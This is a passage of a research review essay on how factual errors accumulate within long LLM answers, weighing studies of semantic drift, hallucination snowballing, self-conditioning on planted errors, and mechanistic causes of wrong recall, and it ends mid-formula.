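A biography written by a model can contain fifty claims. If most of the false ones come late, earlier errors may have caused them, or the model may have started with the facts it is most reliable on. Several studies have measured where errors occur in long answers, but they give different explanations of the cause.

### Scoring one claim at a time

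FActScore, a widely used method from 2023, has a language model split an answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information. "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" gives separate claims about his nationality, profession and birth date. A model then checks each claim against a source, and the score is

precision = supported claims / all claims

A true claim can be marked wrong if the source used to check it doesn't support it. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty which says that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but FActScore marks it wrong because it checks only Flaherty's Wikipedia page. On 786 claims, FActScore matched the majority verdict of three human judges 70% of the time. SAFE, which searches the web for every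 claim, matched it 84% of the time. The paper's own method, which searches the web only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, matched it 89% of the time.

Automatic checkers can make many mistakes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), 235 of 606 flagged instances were errors by the checker and 284 were true hallucinations. Such errors could distort measurements of accuracy by position, because a checker is less likely to find support for obscure claims, which may come late in an answer.

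To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often rescale the position of each claim:

position = (claim number − 1) / (number of claims − 1)

When a claim's position is scaled to the length of the answer, the first claim is at 0 and the last at 1. Measuring error rates per claim also avoids the common mistake of assuming that longer answers contain more errors because their claims are less accurate. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) sorted Kimi K3's financial answers into four groups by number of claims. From the shortest group to the longest, the share of answers with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% to 81%, but the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. Errors accumulated here only because longer answers made more claims.

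### Drift in biographies

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had Llama 2 70B write biographies of 500 people and scored every possible way of splitting each biography in two:

split score = ½ × (share of claims before the split that are right + share of claims after it that are wrong)

The highest split score is the biography's semantic drift score. If 88% of the claims before the best split are right and 78% of those after it are wrong, the score is 0.83. A score of 1 means that every right claim comes before every wrong one.

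The average score was 0.78. Spataru and colleagues say that a biography with no clear separation would score about 0.5, but this baseline is too low because the method picks the best split. Only 45% of the model's claims were right. Suppose that a biography has 44 claims, the first is right, and 24 of the other 43 are wrong, in random order. Splitting it after the first claim already gives a score of 0.78. (They report that excluding splits near the ends changed the scores only slightly.)

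Spataru and colleagues got better evidence from a permutation test, in which they shuffled the claims and checked how often a random order scored as high as the real one. More than 40% of the biographies had significantly high scores, so errors tend to come late in many of them.

In 37% of biographies, however, the best split fell within the first tenth of the claims, so the "late" part covered at least nine-tenths of them. One biography correctly introduced Steve Cummins as a rugby league player, then invented most of his career. A person's profession is easier to know or guess than the clubs he played for, and biographies typically state it first, so this order alone could produce the pattern.

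Drift also varied little with model size. The average drift score was 0.76 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 0.77 for the 13-billion version and 0.78 for the largest, although accuracy rose from 35% to 45%.

Results on other tasks are mixed. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) found that, among image-caption claims that mentioned an object, 7% of first claims included one that wasn't in the picture, compared with 20% of claims from the fourth onwards. But *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic increase in hallucinations towards the end of the long answers it examined.

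### Error rates at the start and the end

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that larger models are less reliable because their accuracy declines faster within an answer. This single-author preprint tests six Qwen3 models, three Llama models and two OLMo models. The prompts covered 64 biographies from FActScore, 401 topics from LongFact++ and 48 entities from WildHallucinations, a benchmark that draws on real conversations with chatbots. Claude checked the models' claims, using web searches for the first two benchmarks and a fixed collection of web pages for the third. Chakrabarti did not have people check a sample of Claude's labels.

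For each model and benchmark, Chakrabarti fitted a curve:

log-odds of a false claim = b₀ + b₁ × position + u

The term *u* differs between answers, so an answer on a difficult topic can have a higher error rate throughout. The main measure compares the two ends of the curve:

relative rise = (end rate − start rate) / start rate

The table shows the Qwen3 results on LongFact++. The end rates and the rises in percentage points follow from Chakrabarti's start rates and relative rises.

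| Model | Start rate | Relative rise | End rate | Rise in points | b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 | 1.14 |

The largest model's error rate rises the most in relative terms, while the 4B model's rises the most in percentage points. The largest model is still the most accurate at both the start and the end, and its error rate at the end is lower than the 1.7B model's at the start.

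The relative rise grows with scale largely because larger models start with fewer errors. If b₁ were 1 for every model, the relative rise would still be about 31% for the 0.6B model and 128% for the 32B model. The actual values of b₁ change little among models of 4B and larger.

Chakrabarti's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase, has the same problem. It comes from the biographies, where the error rate rose by 5.8% in relative terms for the 1.7B model and by 230% for the 32B model. But the smaller model's error rate started at 90%, so it couldn't have risen by more than about 11%.

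The other benchmarks give the claim slightly more support. The 32B model had a higher error rate at the end of an answer than the 14B model on biographies (about 45% against 36%) and on WildHallucinations (85% against 70%), although the uncertainty ranges for biographies overlap. But across all three benchmarks and all three families, the largest model had a lower error rate at the end than the smallest. Accuracy does decline within an answer in these data, but describing that pattern as "bigger models are less reliable" is misleading.

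Comparing the ends of answers is also slightly unfair to larger models. In the biographies, Qwen3-32B averaged 7.9 claims and Qwen3-0.6B averaged 4.5, so the larger model's last claim was typically its eighth and may have concerned a more obscure fact. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) likewise found that larger Pythia models state more facts per biography.

### One false claim after another

Chakrabarti also compared how often a claim was false after a false claim and after a true one:

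ratio = P(false | previous claim false) / P(false | previous claim true)

For the four Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B on LongFact++, this ratio rose with model size from 1.08 to 1.71. These figures include only answers that contained both true and false claims, to exclude topics that a model knew completely or not at all. Without this restriction, the ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85.

Here, too, much of the increase in the ratio comes from a smaller denominator. In the 0.6B model, 80% of claims that followed a false claim were false, compared with 74% of those that followed a true one. In the 8B model, these figures were 50% and 29%. The difference is 6 points in the smallest model and 20 or 21 points in each of the other three, so it doesn't grow in models larger than 1.7B. In a smaller test in which the models always chose the most likely token, the ratio peaked at 2.14 for the 4B model and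 was lower for the 8B and 14B models.

Restricting the analysis to mixed answers only partly controls for difficulty. Suppose a model gets 20% of claims wrong in half of its answers and 60% wrong in the other half, and no error affects any other. A claim is then false 50% of the time after a false one and 33% of the time after a true one. The ratio is 1.5, close to the 1.54 that Chakrabarti reports for the 4B model, even without snowballing. Splitting sentences can also turn one mistake into several false claims. For example, if a model credits an author with the wrong novel, the claims about the novel's publication date and the prize it won may both be false.

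Zhao and colleagues reduced the first problem by subtracting each answer's own error rate before comparing its claims. In biographies by GPT-4o, errors in neighbouring claims were only weakly correlated (about 0.1), and errors further apart were not significantly correlated. The correlation between neighbouring claims for Chakrabarti's three larger models is about 0.2, but this includes differences between answers.

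### Disagreement with a stronger model

Chakrabarti attributes the decline to a particular kind of disagreement between a model and a stronger one, usually a larger model from the same family. For each token *x* that could come next,

δ(x) = log p(x) − log p*(x)

where *p* is the model's probability and *p\** is the stronger model's. Averaged over the tokens the model might choose, the squared disagreement has two parts:

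mean of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ

For example, a model might give two possible birth years a probability of 50% each, while the stronger model gives them 90% and 10%. The values of δ are −0.59 and 1.61, with a mean of 0.51 and a variance of 1.21. The squared mean is 0.26, so most of the squared disagreement is variance, which Chakrabarti calls "risk".

From Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-14B, the variance's share of the squared disagreement rose from 31% to 49%. The variance itself fell, but its share rose because the squared mean shrank faster. Two models can also disagree without either stating a falsehood, because they can prefer different wording for the same fact.

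The model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the stronger model both rose sharply at the first false claim in an answer. The uncertainty lost half of its rise in less than a token, while the standard deviation of δ took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to do so. Chakrabarti infers that the model continues confidently from a mistake while remaining at risk of another. But a few tokens cover only part of a sentence, and the standard deviation then settled within about 10% of its level before the false claim, so its rise can't easily explain errors several sentences later.

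### Reducing the variance

To test whether the variance causes errors, Chakrabarti ran each model alongside a stronger one. Whenever the model gave the stronger model's favourite token far too little probability, the program changed the model's probabilities for a few tokens:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the original mean of δ. The value of λ sets how far the variance falls, and ν keeps the mean at μ. The method moves probability away from tokens on which the models disagree unusually strongly in either direction, so it doesn't simply steer the model towards the stronger model's answer.

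The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% in relative terms across six models from the three families. It dropped from 35% to 13% in Qwen3-8B, and from 46% to 12% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The answers stayed about the same length, and the number of claims changed by less than 10%.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The Qwen3 and OLMo models had only 20 to 23 answers per condition, and Chakrabarti chose the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. For comparison, increasing the variance gave little or no improvement in the four Qwen3 and OLMo models. In the two Llama models, this comparison failed because a limit in the program turned the intended increase into a decrease.

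The method needs a stronger model at every step, and Chakrabarti presents the results as an upper limit on what a practical version could achieve. The experiment also doesn't establish that errors snowball, because the program intervened on 16 to 48 tokens per answer and could have prevented later errors directly, even if earlier errors had no effect on them.

A more targeted version changed only the tokens between two consecutive false claims and prevented between 21% and 60% of the second errors. But Chakrabarti selected cases in which the second claim was false, so almost any change to the text gave the model another chance to get it right. Going by the rates in mixed answers, a claim that follows a false one is true about 32% of the time in the 1.7B model, 40% in the 4B model and 50% in the 8B model. The intervention prevented 21–28%, 50–52% and 33–39% of the errors in these models respectively,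 which is not consistently better than generating the claim again.

### Semantic entropy on later errors

Chakrabarti also found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first in a run. In Qwen3-8B, for example, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. Four models together made 10,900 of these later errors and 2,858 first errors. Chakrabarti concludes that detectors based on a model's own uncertainty miss the most common kind of error.

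The measurement doesn't quite show this. Chakrabarti generated 25 answers to each prompt and recorded whether each supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Entropy is low when most answers fall into the same category. If 24 of them don't mention the claim and one supports it, the entropy is 0.168, even though the model almost never makes the claim. A minor detail late in an answer could easily produce this result. The comparison also leaves out true claims, so it can't show how well semantic entropy separates true claims from false ones.

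### Obscure facts tend to come last

Error rates can rise along an answer in the same way with or without snowballing. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being false after a true claim and a 50% chance after a false one. The error rates for the first four claims are then 10%, 14%, 15.6% and 16.2%. Independent claims that become harder to get right could produce the same sequence.

Chakrabarti tried to control for missing knowledge by dividing the WildHallucinations entities into those with and without a Wikipedia page. Accuracy declined significantly in 10 of 11 models for entities with a page and in 6 of 11 for those without. This controls for how obscure the subject is, but not for how obscure each claim is.

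In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) controlled which facts appeared by asking 16 models five questions about each of 600 topics, both separately and in one long query. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact to 30% on the fifth. Accuracy was higher after a run of correct answers (57% after four) and lower after a run of errors (24% after three). The researchers interpret this pattern as snowballing, but a run of correct answers may only indicate an easy topic, since half the topics came from popular Wikipedia pages and half from obscure ones.

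The fifth question may also have been harder than the first, since a language model wrote each set from a Wikipedia article and could have started with the central facts. Shuffling the questions would control for this, as would comparing accuracy at each position with accuracy on the same questions asked separately.

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 to 500 words and found that precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% as the length increased. They tested whether the amount of preceding text mattered by having the model write about a person's early life or personal life, then add 200 words about the person's career. The career section stayed about 92.5% accurate whether the first section had roughly 100 words or more than 400. A longer first section would normally contain more errors, so this is also evidence against strong snowballing between sections.

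Zhao and colleagues then compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. They combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics equally, and found that precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when each answer covered two parts. For early life and career, for example, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. They conclude that the model runs out of reliable facts about a topic and then produces less certain ones.

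This is the best evidence that obscurity explains much of the decline, but it comes from one model writing biographies. Snowballing within a topic could produce the same result if an error about someone's career affects later claims about that career more than it affects claims about childhood. Separating these explanations requires changing the earlier text, but the results of such experiments can also be hard to interpret. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), replacing an early error with the right fact reduced later errors, but replacing it with a different error reduced them about as much.

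A model that runs out of reliable facts may still encode others that it fails to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models encode facts from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages almost as often as facts from popular ones, but have more trouble recalling them. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples may be such a recall failure. In a 200-word biography, GPT-4o wrote that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, which they mark as false. In its 100-word biography of him, the model had dated his term from February 2010.

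## Experiments that plant or remove earlier errors

If one false claim causes the next, changing the first should change what follows. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied overshadowing, named snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* and tested it on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it isn't.

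They wrote 500 yes/no questions of each of three kinds:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (the right answer is always yes)
- whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college (always no)
- whether a traveller can get from one city to another, given a list of 12 flights (always no)

Both models began more than 95% of their replies with "Yes" or "No". A transformer does only a limited amount of computation per token, too little to test a large number for factors, so the first word is partly a guess. That word commits the model to an answer, and the explanation has to agree with it. A prime number has no factors other than 1 and itself, so any others the model offers must be false.

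Zhang and colleagues extracted the false claim from each explanation and asked the same model about it separately. The table shows how often each model answered the original question wrongly and how often it then rejected its own justification.

| Questions | ChatGPT wrong | ChatGPT rejects own claim | GPT-4 wrong | GPT-4 rejects own claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
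| Primes | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 64% | 87% | 74% |

The paper gives averages of 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. (The ChatGPT average uses 68.6% for the senators, but the paper's own counts, 98 of 153, give 64%.)

The prime-number results are weaker evidence because a general tendency to say no could produce them. A model with that tendency would deny that 9677 is prime, then correctly deny that it is divisible by 13 or any other factor the model had proposed, and so appear to recognise its mistake. The flight questions don't have this problem, because the model says yes to the route and no to one of its legs. Checking a claim is also easier than producing one, so the results don't show how often a model would have made the same false claim if its first word had not been wrong.

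Asking the models to think step by step reduced wrong answers from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4, which suggests that most errors came from answering too early. The prompt didn't stop false claims from leading to others. ChatGPT once listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then used the nonexistent flight in its next step.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published results for newer models on these questions. Models that generate reasoning before answering don't have to guess with their first word, so they would probably answer most of the questions correctly.

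The closest test is in *From Architecture to Output*, which used obscure factual questions and three instruction-tuned models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. The researchers kept 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. The models corrected themselves in none of these answers. When the researchers replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. They also tried replacing it with a different wrong fact. Among the 97 answers that the model continued after both replacements, 45% contained a later error after the right fact and 39% after the different wrong fact, a difference that could easily be chance.

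Newer models, including one that reasons first, still elaborate on their mistakes. Part of the improvement must come from selecting answers with bad continuations, as in Chakrabarti's test on consecutive false claims. When asked the 111 original questions again, the models answered only 2 correctly, so these errors began with missing knowledge. The experiment didn't include Zhang and colleagues' step of asking models about their later claims separately, so the models may still have been able to reject some of those claims.

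### A running sum with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no stored knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its value to a running total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

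A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't make every later turn an error. For example, a model that wrote 60 instead of 57 gets the next turn right if it correctly adds the next value to 60.

The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with thinking turned off. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on, which contradicts the constant error rate assumed in LeCun's formula.

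To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, setting the share of wrong totals themselves. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. This splits the decline into two parts:

total decline = (accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 100 after correct answers) + (accuracy at turn 100 after correct answers − accuracy at turn 100 after errors)

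Suppose a model's accuracy is 98% at the start, 90% after 99 correct answers and 70% after an equally long history with many errors. Length accounts for 8 points of the decline, and self-conditioning, the effect of the earlier errors, accounts for the other 20.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, a hard topic or a weak model can't explain the further decline. The error ratios that Chakrabarti measured in ordinary answers are much weaker evidence that earlier errors cause later ones.

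Larger models were more accurate over long histories. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. According to a figure caption in the paper, self-conditioning increases with model size. The main text claims only that size doesn't remove it, which is safer because a model that is nearly perfect after a correct history has more accuracy to lose, so a larger drop needn't mean that it is more sensitive to errors.

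### Thinking, shorter histories and self-checks

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, which may help by giving each turn a fresh start. The thinking the researchers inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers. If the models instead recalculated the total from the list of words, the planted errors had little opportunity to affect them.

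Step-by-step reasoning alone didn't protect Gemma 3 models from planted errors. They still became less accurate as the errors increased, even with their earlier reasoning left in the conversation. The thinking models differ from them in training, model family and what remains in the conversation history, so this comparison doesn't show which difference protects the thinking models.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right final answer even after researchers plant an error in their chain of thought. But Gekhman and colleagues' work on recall found that false intermediate facts in a model's thinking make a false answer more likely.

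Sinha and colleagues tried showing non-thinking models only the most recent turns, and Gemma 3 12B improved as this window became shorter. This method works for a running sum, where the model needs only the last total and the dictionary, but a model writing a long report also needs to see its opening. A shorter window also removes both text and errors, so we can't tell from the improvement whether the amount of text or the errors in it had hurt performance.

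They also instructed models to check the previous total before each new addition and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used up the available context and its accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

### Counting and local processing

An overall accuracy score doesn't show which part of a task has failed. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separated the parts with a 400-step bookkeeping task for Qwen3-8B, again with thinking turned off. Each record contained a short code and two numbers. The model had to number the record, copy the code in capitals and add the two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Its replies, including any mistakes, stayed in the history.

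Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines. The model never lost count in 16,000 steps, and it copied or added wrongly in less than 1% of cases. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 40 runs, and on one machine 63% of its lines had a wrong number. The error rate for copying and adding barely changed (on that machine, it was 0.77% without the block and 0.58% with it), though the uncertainty is too large to rule out a moderate effect.

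In a follow-up, Serval planted a single error at about step 100 by changing the number in the model's own reply to one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each new message began with the correct number, the count returned to normal in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

Serval then combined the irrelevant blocks with different reminders. Over 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs with the blocks alone, in none when an exact reminder preceded every message, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length took the reminder's place. One reminder after the first mistake was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that needed it, the count recovered and stayed right in four, recovered and failed again in four, and never recovered in five. (One recovered only briefly, and one ended too soon to tell.)

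Serval acknowledges that the reminders came from a program with access to the correct count, which a real system might not have. The results also cover only one model family and a count that always goes up by one.

### Length without error

Accuracy declines somewhat even without earlier mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues found using correct histories. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) goes further with its working hypothesis that a model's own earlier output can lower its accuracy even when that output is irrelevant to the current problem.

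The number of tokens explains Serval's counting errors poorly. The irrelevant block made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, while the undisturbed runs kept growing for another 300 steps without a counting error. A shorter block, which listed the codes already seen, also did more damage, with the first counting error at a median of step 18, compared with step 114 for the irrelevant block. The errors seem to depend on text appearing between the model's last number and the point where it writes the next one, though Serval's attempt to separate the block's content from its form was inconclusive.

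Errors can also increase because later steps are harder, as Serval's duplicates show. The model mishandled duplicates about six times as often after step 200 as before it. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, although this left just ten errors after step 200 on the two machines together. Later steps were harder because the model had more codes to remember, some of which had appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier. When a duplicate came 5 or 40 steps after the original, the model missed it no more often late in the run than early on.

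Programming tasks allow a more direct comparison between the effects of errors and length. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small models scored 6.1 percentage points lower when shown their own failed program, but no lower when shown a comparable amount of correct code for other problems. The drop disappeared at 7 billion parameters. The paper concludes that errors cause the drop, but the failed program was also the only code written for the problem at hand. Showing the model a failed program for a different problem would separate the effect of errors from the effect of seeing code for the same problem.

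### From sums to biographies

Planted errors had much less effect in the one comparable test on biographies. Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies less accurate, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model write the rest. The changes lowered the share of true claims in the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. The share fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and rose from 90.8% to 91.2% across everything after the first sentence.

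This is good evidence that an early mistake doesn't spoil a whole biography. It is weaker evidence against snowballing in general, because little else in a biography depends on a birth date. If the first sentence had described Ford as a racing driver, the model might have invented races for him. The biographies that continued from a false sentence also contained slightly fewer claims, so the model may have left out some details it would otherwise have got wrong.

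Errors are also easier to detect in the running sum than in a biography. The prompt for the running sum contains everything needed to check a total, and a history can consist entirely of wrong totals. A biography contains only the claims, so a model that hasn't encoded Ford's birth date can't detect that the sentence is false. An error that the model can't detect gives it no sign that the text is unreliable. Self-conditioning should therefore be strongest where the model has encoded the right fact. *From Architecture to Output* tested the opposite case with its obscure questions.

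Work by AI agents may resemble the running sum more closely, since an agent performs many similar steps and sees the results. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. An agent that repeats a useless search may be stuck for reasons other than self-conditioning.

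### Consistency, imitation and copying

A model might err after its own errors because it stays consistent with what it has claimed. The false factors of 9677 fit this explanation well, since the model's first word commits it to giving some. Serval's planted count also fits, since every later number follows correctly from the one before. Sinha and colleagues' scoring method wouldn't count those later numbers as errors.

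Self-conditioning in the running sum needs another explanation, because a wrong total at turn 40 doesn't require a wrong addition at turn 41. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to models' tendency to continue the pattern of a text. After a page of mistakes, the most likely continuation may be another mistake, as if the model were imitating a careless author. They note that learning from examples in a prompt relies on the same tendency. The biographies provide little evidence about imitation, because one inaccurate sentence is a much weaker sign of carelessness than dozens of wrong totals.

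Models may repeat many errors by copying earlier text. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), planting earlier mistakes in a conversation lowered models' average performance by 10% to 62%, and the models often gave the same wrong answer again. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined why small agents repeat a command that has just failed. In six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, most of the increase in the failed command's probability came simply from the command appearing in the text. Marking it as failed made the models slightly more likely to repeat it.

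Attention seems to contribute to copying. *From Architecture to Output* also planted false facts in short texts, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia. Pythia 2.8B, which uses attention, repeated the false fact in 650 of 666 cases. Mamba 2.8B, a model with similar training data but no attention, repeated it in 566. However, the prompt asked for answers based only on the text, so the models were following instructions when they repeated the false fact.

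Consistency and imitation would both explain why models rarely stop to correct themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output, even though they correct the same errors when they come from outside. Adding "Wait" after these errors led the models to correct many of them. The paper suggests that non-reasoning models seldom produce such words on their own, even when they know enough to correct the mistake, because the words are rare in their training data.

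## Tests that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers know the source of an error they planted, but five tests could help them find the cause of one that turns up in ordinary use. They can ask the model the question alone in a new conversation, or put it at the end of a passage like the one the model learned the fact from. They can change the features that mark an entity as known or unknown, or remove the suspected competing concept. They can also correct the earlier text and let the model continue.

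The table gives the result each explanation predicts. The recognition explanation has two columns, one for familiar-name errors, where the model lacks the fact, and one for blocked recall, where it doesn't recognise the name. The last column assumes the model has encoded the fact.

| Test | Plain ignorance | Familiar-name error | Blocked recall | Competing concept | Earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
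| Ask alone | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, unless the competitor came from the surrounding text | Right |
| Ask within a passage | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Usually right | Right |
| Change recognition features | Still wrong | Refusal when "known" is weakened | Right when "known" is strengthened | Little change | Little change |
| Remove the competitor | Another wrong answer | Another wrong answer | Another wrong answer | Right | Little change |
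| Correct earlier text | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, unless the competitor came from that text | Right |

The model lacks the relevant fact in both familiar-name errors and plain ignorance, so only the recognition test separates them. In plain ignorance, the model answers even though its features already mark the name as unfamiliar, and weakening the "known" feature changes nothing. The test has to keep that feature within its natural range.

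If a model answers a question correctly without being given a passage, it has encoded the fact, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) extends this test by rewording the question. If the model answers any version correctly, the paper calls the original error a semantic illusion, and otherwise a confabulation. It describes the knowledge in a confabulation as absent or inaccessible. Adding a passage to the question can sometimes show which of these is the case, whereas rewording can't.

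The passage must not contain the answer. The profiles that Hu and colleagues supplied in their scientist questions contained the decisive facts, so they would also have corrected errors caused by ignorance. The two questions they asked separately are more informative. No model answered both wrongly in more than 5.5% of the cases where it made an error.

A competing concept can also cause an error when the prompt contains everything the model needs, which is why the table says "usually right". In an example from Hu and colleagues, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

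### Failed retrieval and failed selection

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) sorted wrong answers by whether the model had failed to retrieve attributes when processing the name or to select the right one later.

They took about 80,000 incomplete factual sentences from the ParaRel dataset, keeping only relations with a single right answer for each subject. For every error, they translated the output of each MLP at the name's last token into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. If the right answer reached the top 1% in at least one layer, they assumed that the model had retrieved it but later attention heads had failed to select it. They called this an extraction error, and all other errors enrichment errors.

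| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 25,478 | 22% | 78% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25% | 31,110 | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-J | 27% | 23,831 | 67% | 33% |

The threshold is easy to meet. The top 1% contains 320 tokens in Llama 2 and 502 in the other two models, enough for nearly every country. A model could therefore pass even if it represented only that the answer was a country. The right answer can also pass at any layer. If a token had an independent 1% chance in each of Llama 2's 32 layers, it would pass more than a quarter of the time. Neighbouring layers probably give similar rankings, which would lower this figure.

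Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment errors because it lacks general knowledge. But GPT-J was slightly more accurate than Pythia, though on a somewhat different set of questions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that translating a model's activity into vocabulary words is only approximate, especially in early layers, and it may work less well in GPT-J.

They then used activation patching to check the two groups. They ran each question normally and again with random noise added to the name, keeping only noise that made the model favour the right answer over its original wrong one. Copying one component's activity between the runs showed how much it affected

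log [p(wrong answer) / p(right answer)]

The largest effects came from lower MLPs at the name for enrichment errors and from upper attention layers at the final token for extraction errors. This supports separating the two kinds of error, but the paper's descriptions of the copying conflict, with one going from the noisy run to the normal one and the other going the opposite way. The measure also compares only two answers, so noise, which can't supply a missing fact, could still improve the score by weakening the wrong answer, even if a third answer then became the most likely.

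The noise made the model favour the right answer in 55% of attempts on extraction errors but only 14% on enrichment errors, as one would expect if the right answer was already closer to being the model's top choice in extraction errors. The evidence on uncertainty is contradictory. The text says that models were less certain when they made enrichment errors, but the reported entropy is slightly higher for extraction errors (4.76 against 4.54).

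The groups aren't fully separate either. In enrichment errors, the later heads also failed to favour the right answer, because the early layers had given them too little to select from. Yu and colleagues assign such errors to the earlier stage.

Their division has since appeared in general classifications of hallucination. Cossio's review, for example, lists insufficient knowledge representation and failure in information extraction as separate causes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* builds on the same account of recall but sorts errors differently. It blocked attention to the name, measured how much the output probabilities changed, and classed an error as association-based if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Only 1,406 of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 errors (16%) and 14% of Mistral 7B's were association-based by this test.

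An extraction error should normally depend on information from the name, so the gap between 16% and Llama 2's 78% is striking. The models, questions and thresholds all differ. Yu and colleagues use a lenient threshold, while one set at the average for correct answers is strict, since many correct answers must fall below it. Neither percentage reliably estimates how many errors come from a particular mechanism.

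### Several tests on the same errors

The study closest to a combined test is *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which uses the scientist questions and similar ones about other subjects. In one example, a model must say which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton, perhaps because it associates the label more strongly with him.

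For 1,334 wrong answers about scientists, Tong and colleagues asked about the decisive facts separately and ran each original question six more times. Some models tend to answer "yes" to everything, so they compared the odds of a "yes" for the two candidates:

knowledge score = odds for the right person / (odds for the right person + odds for the other person)

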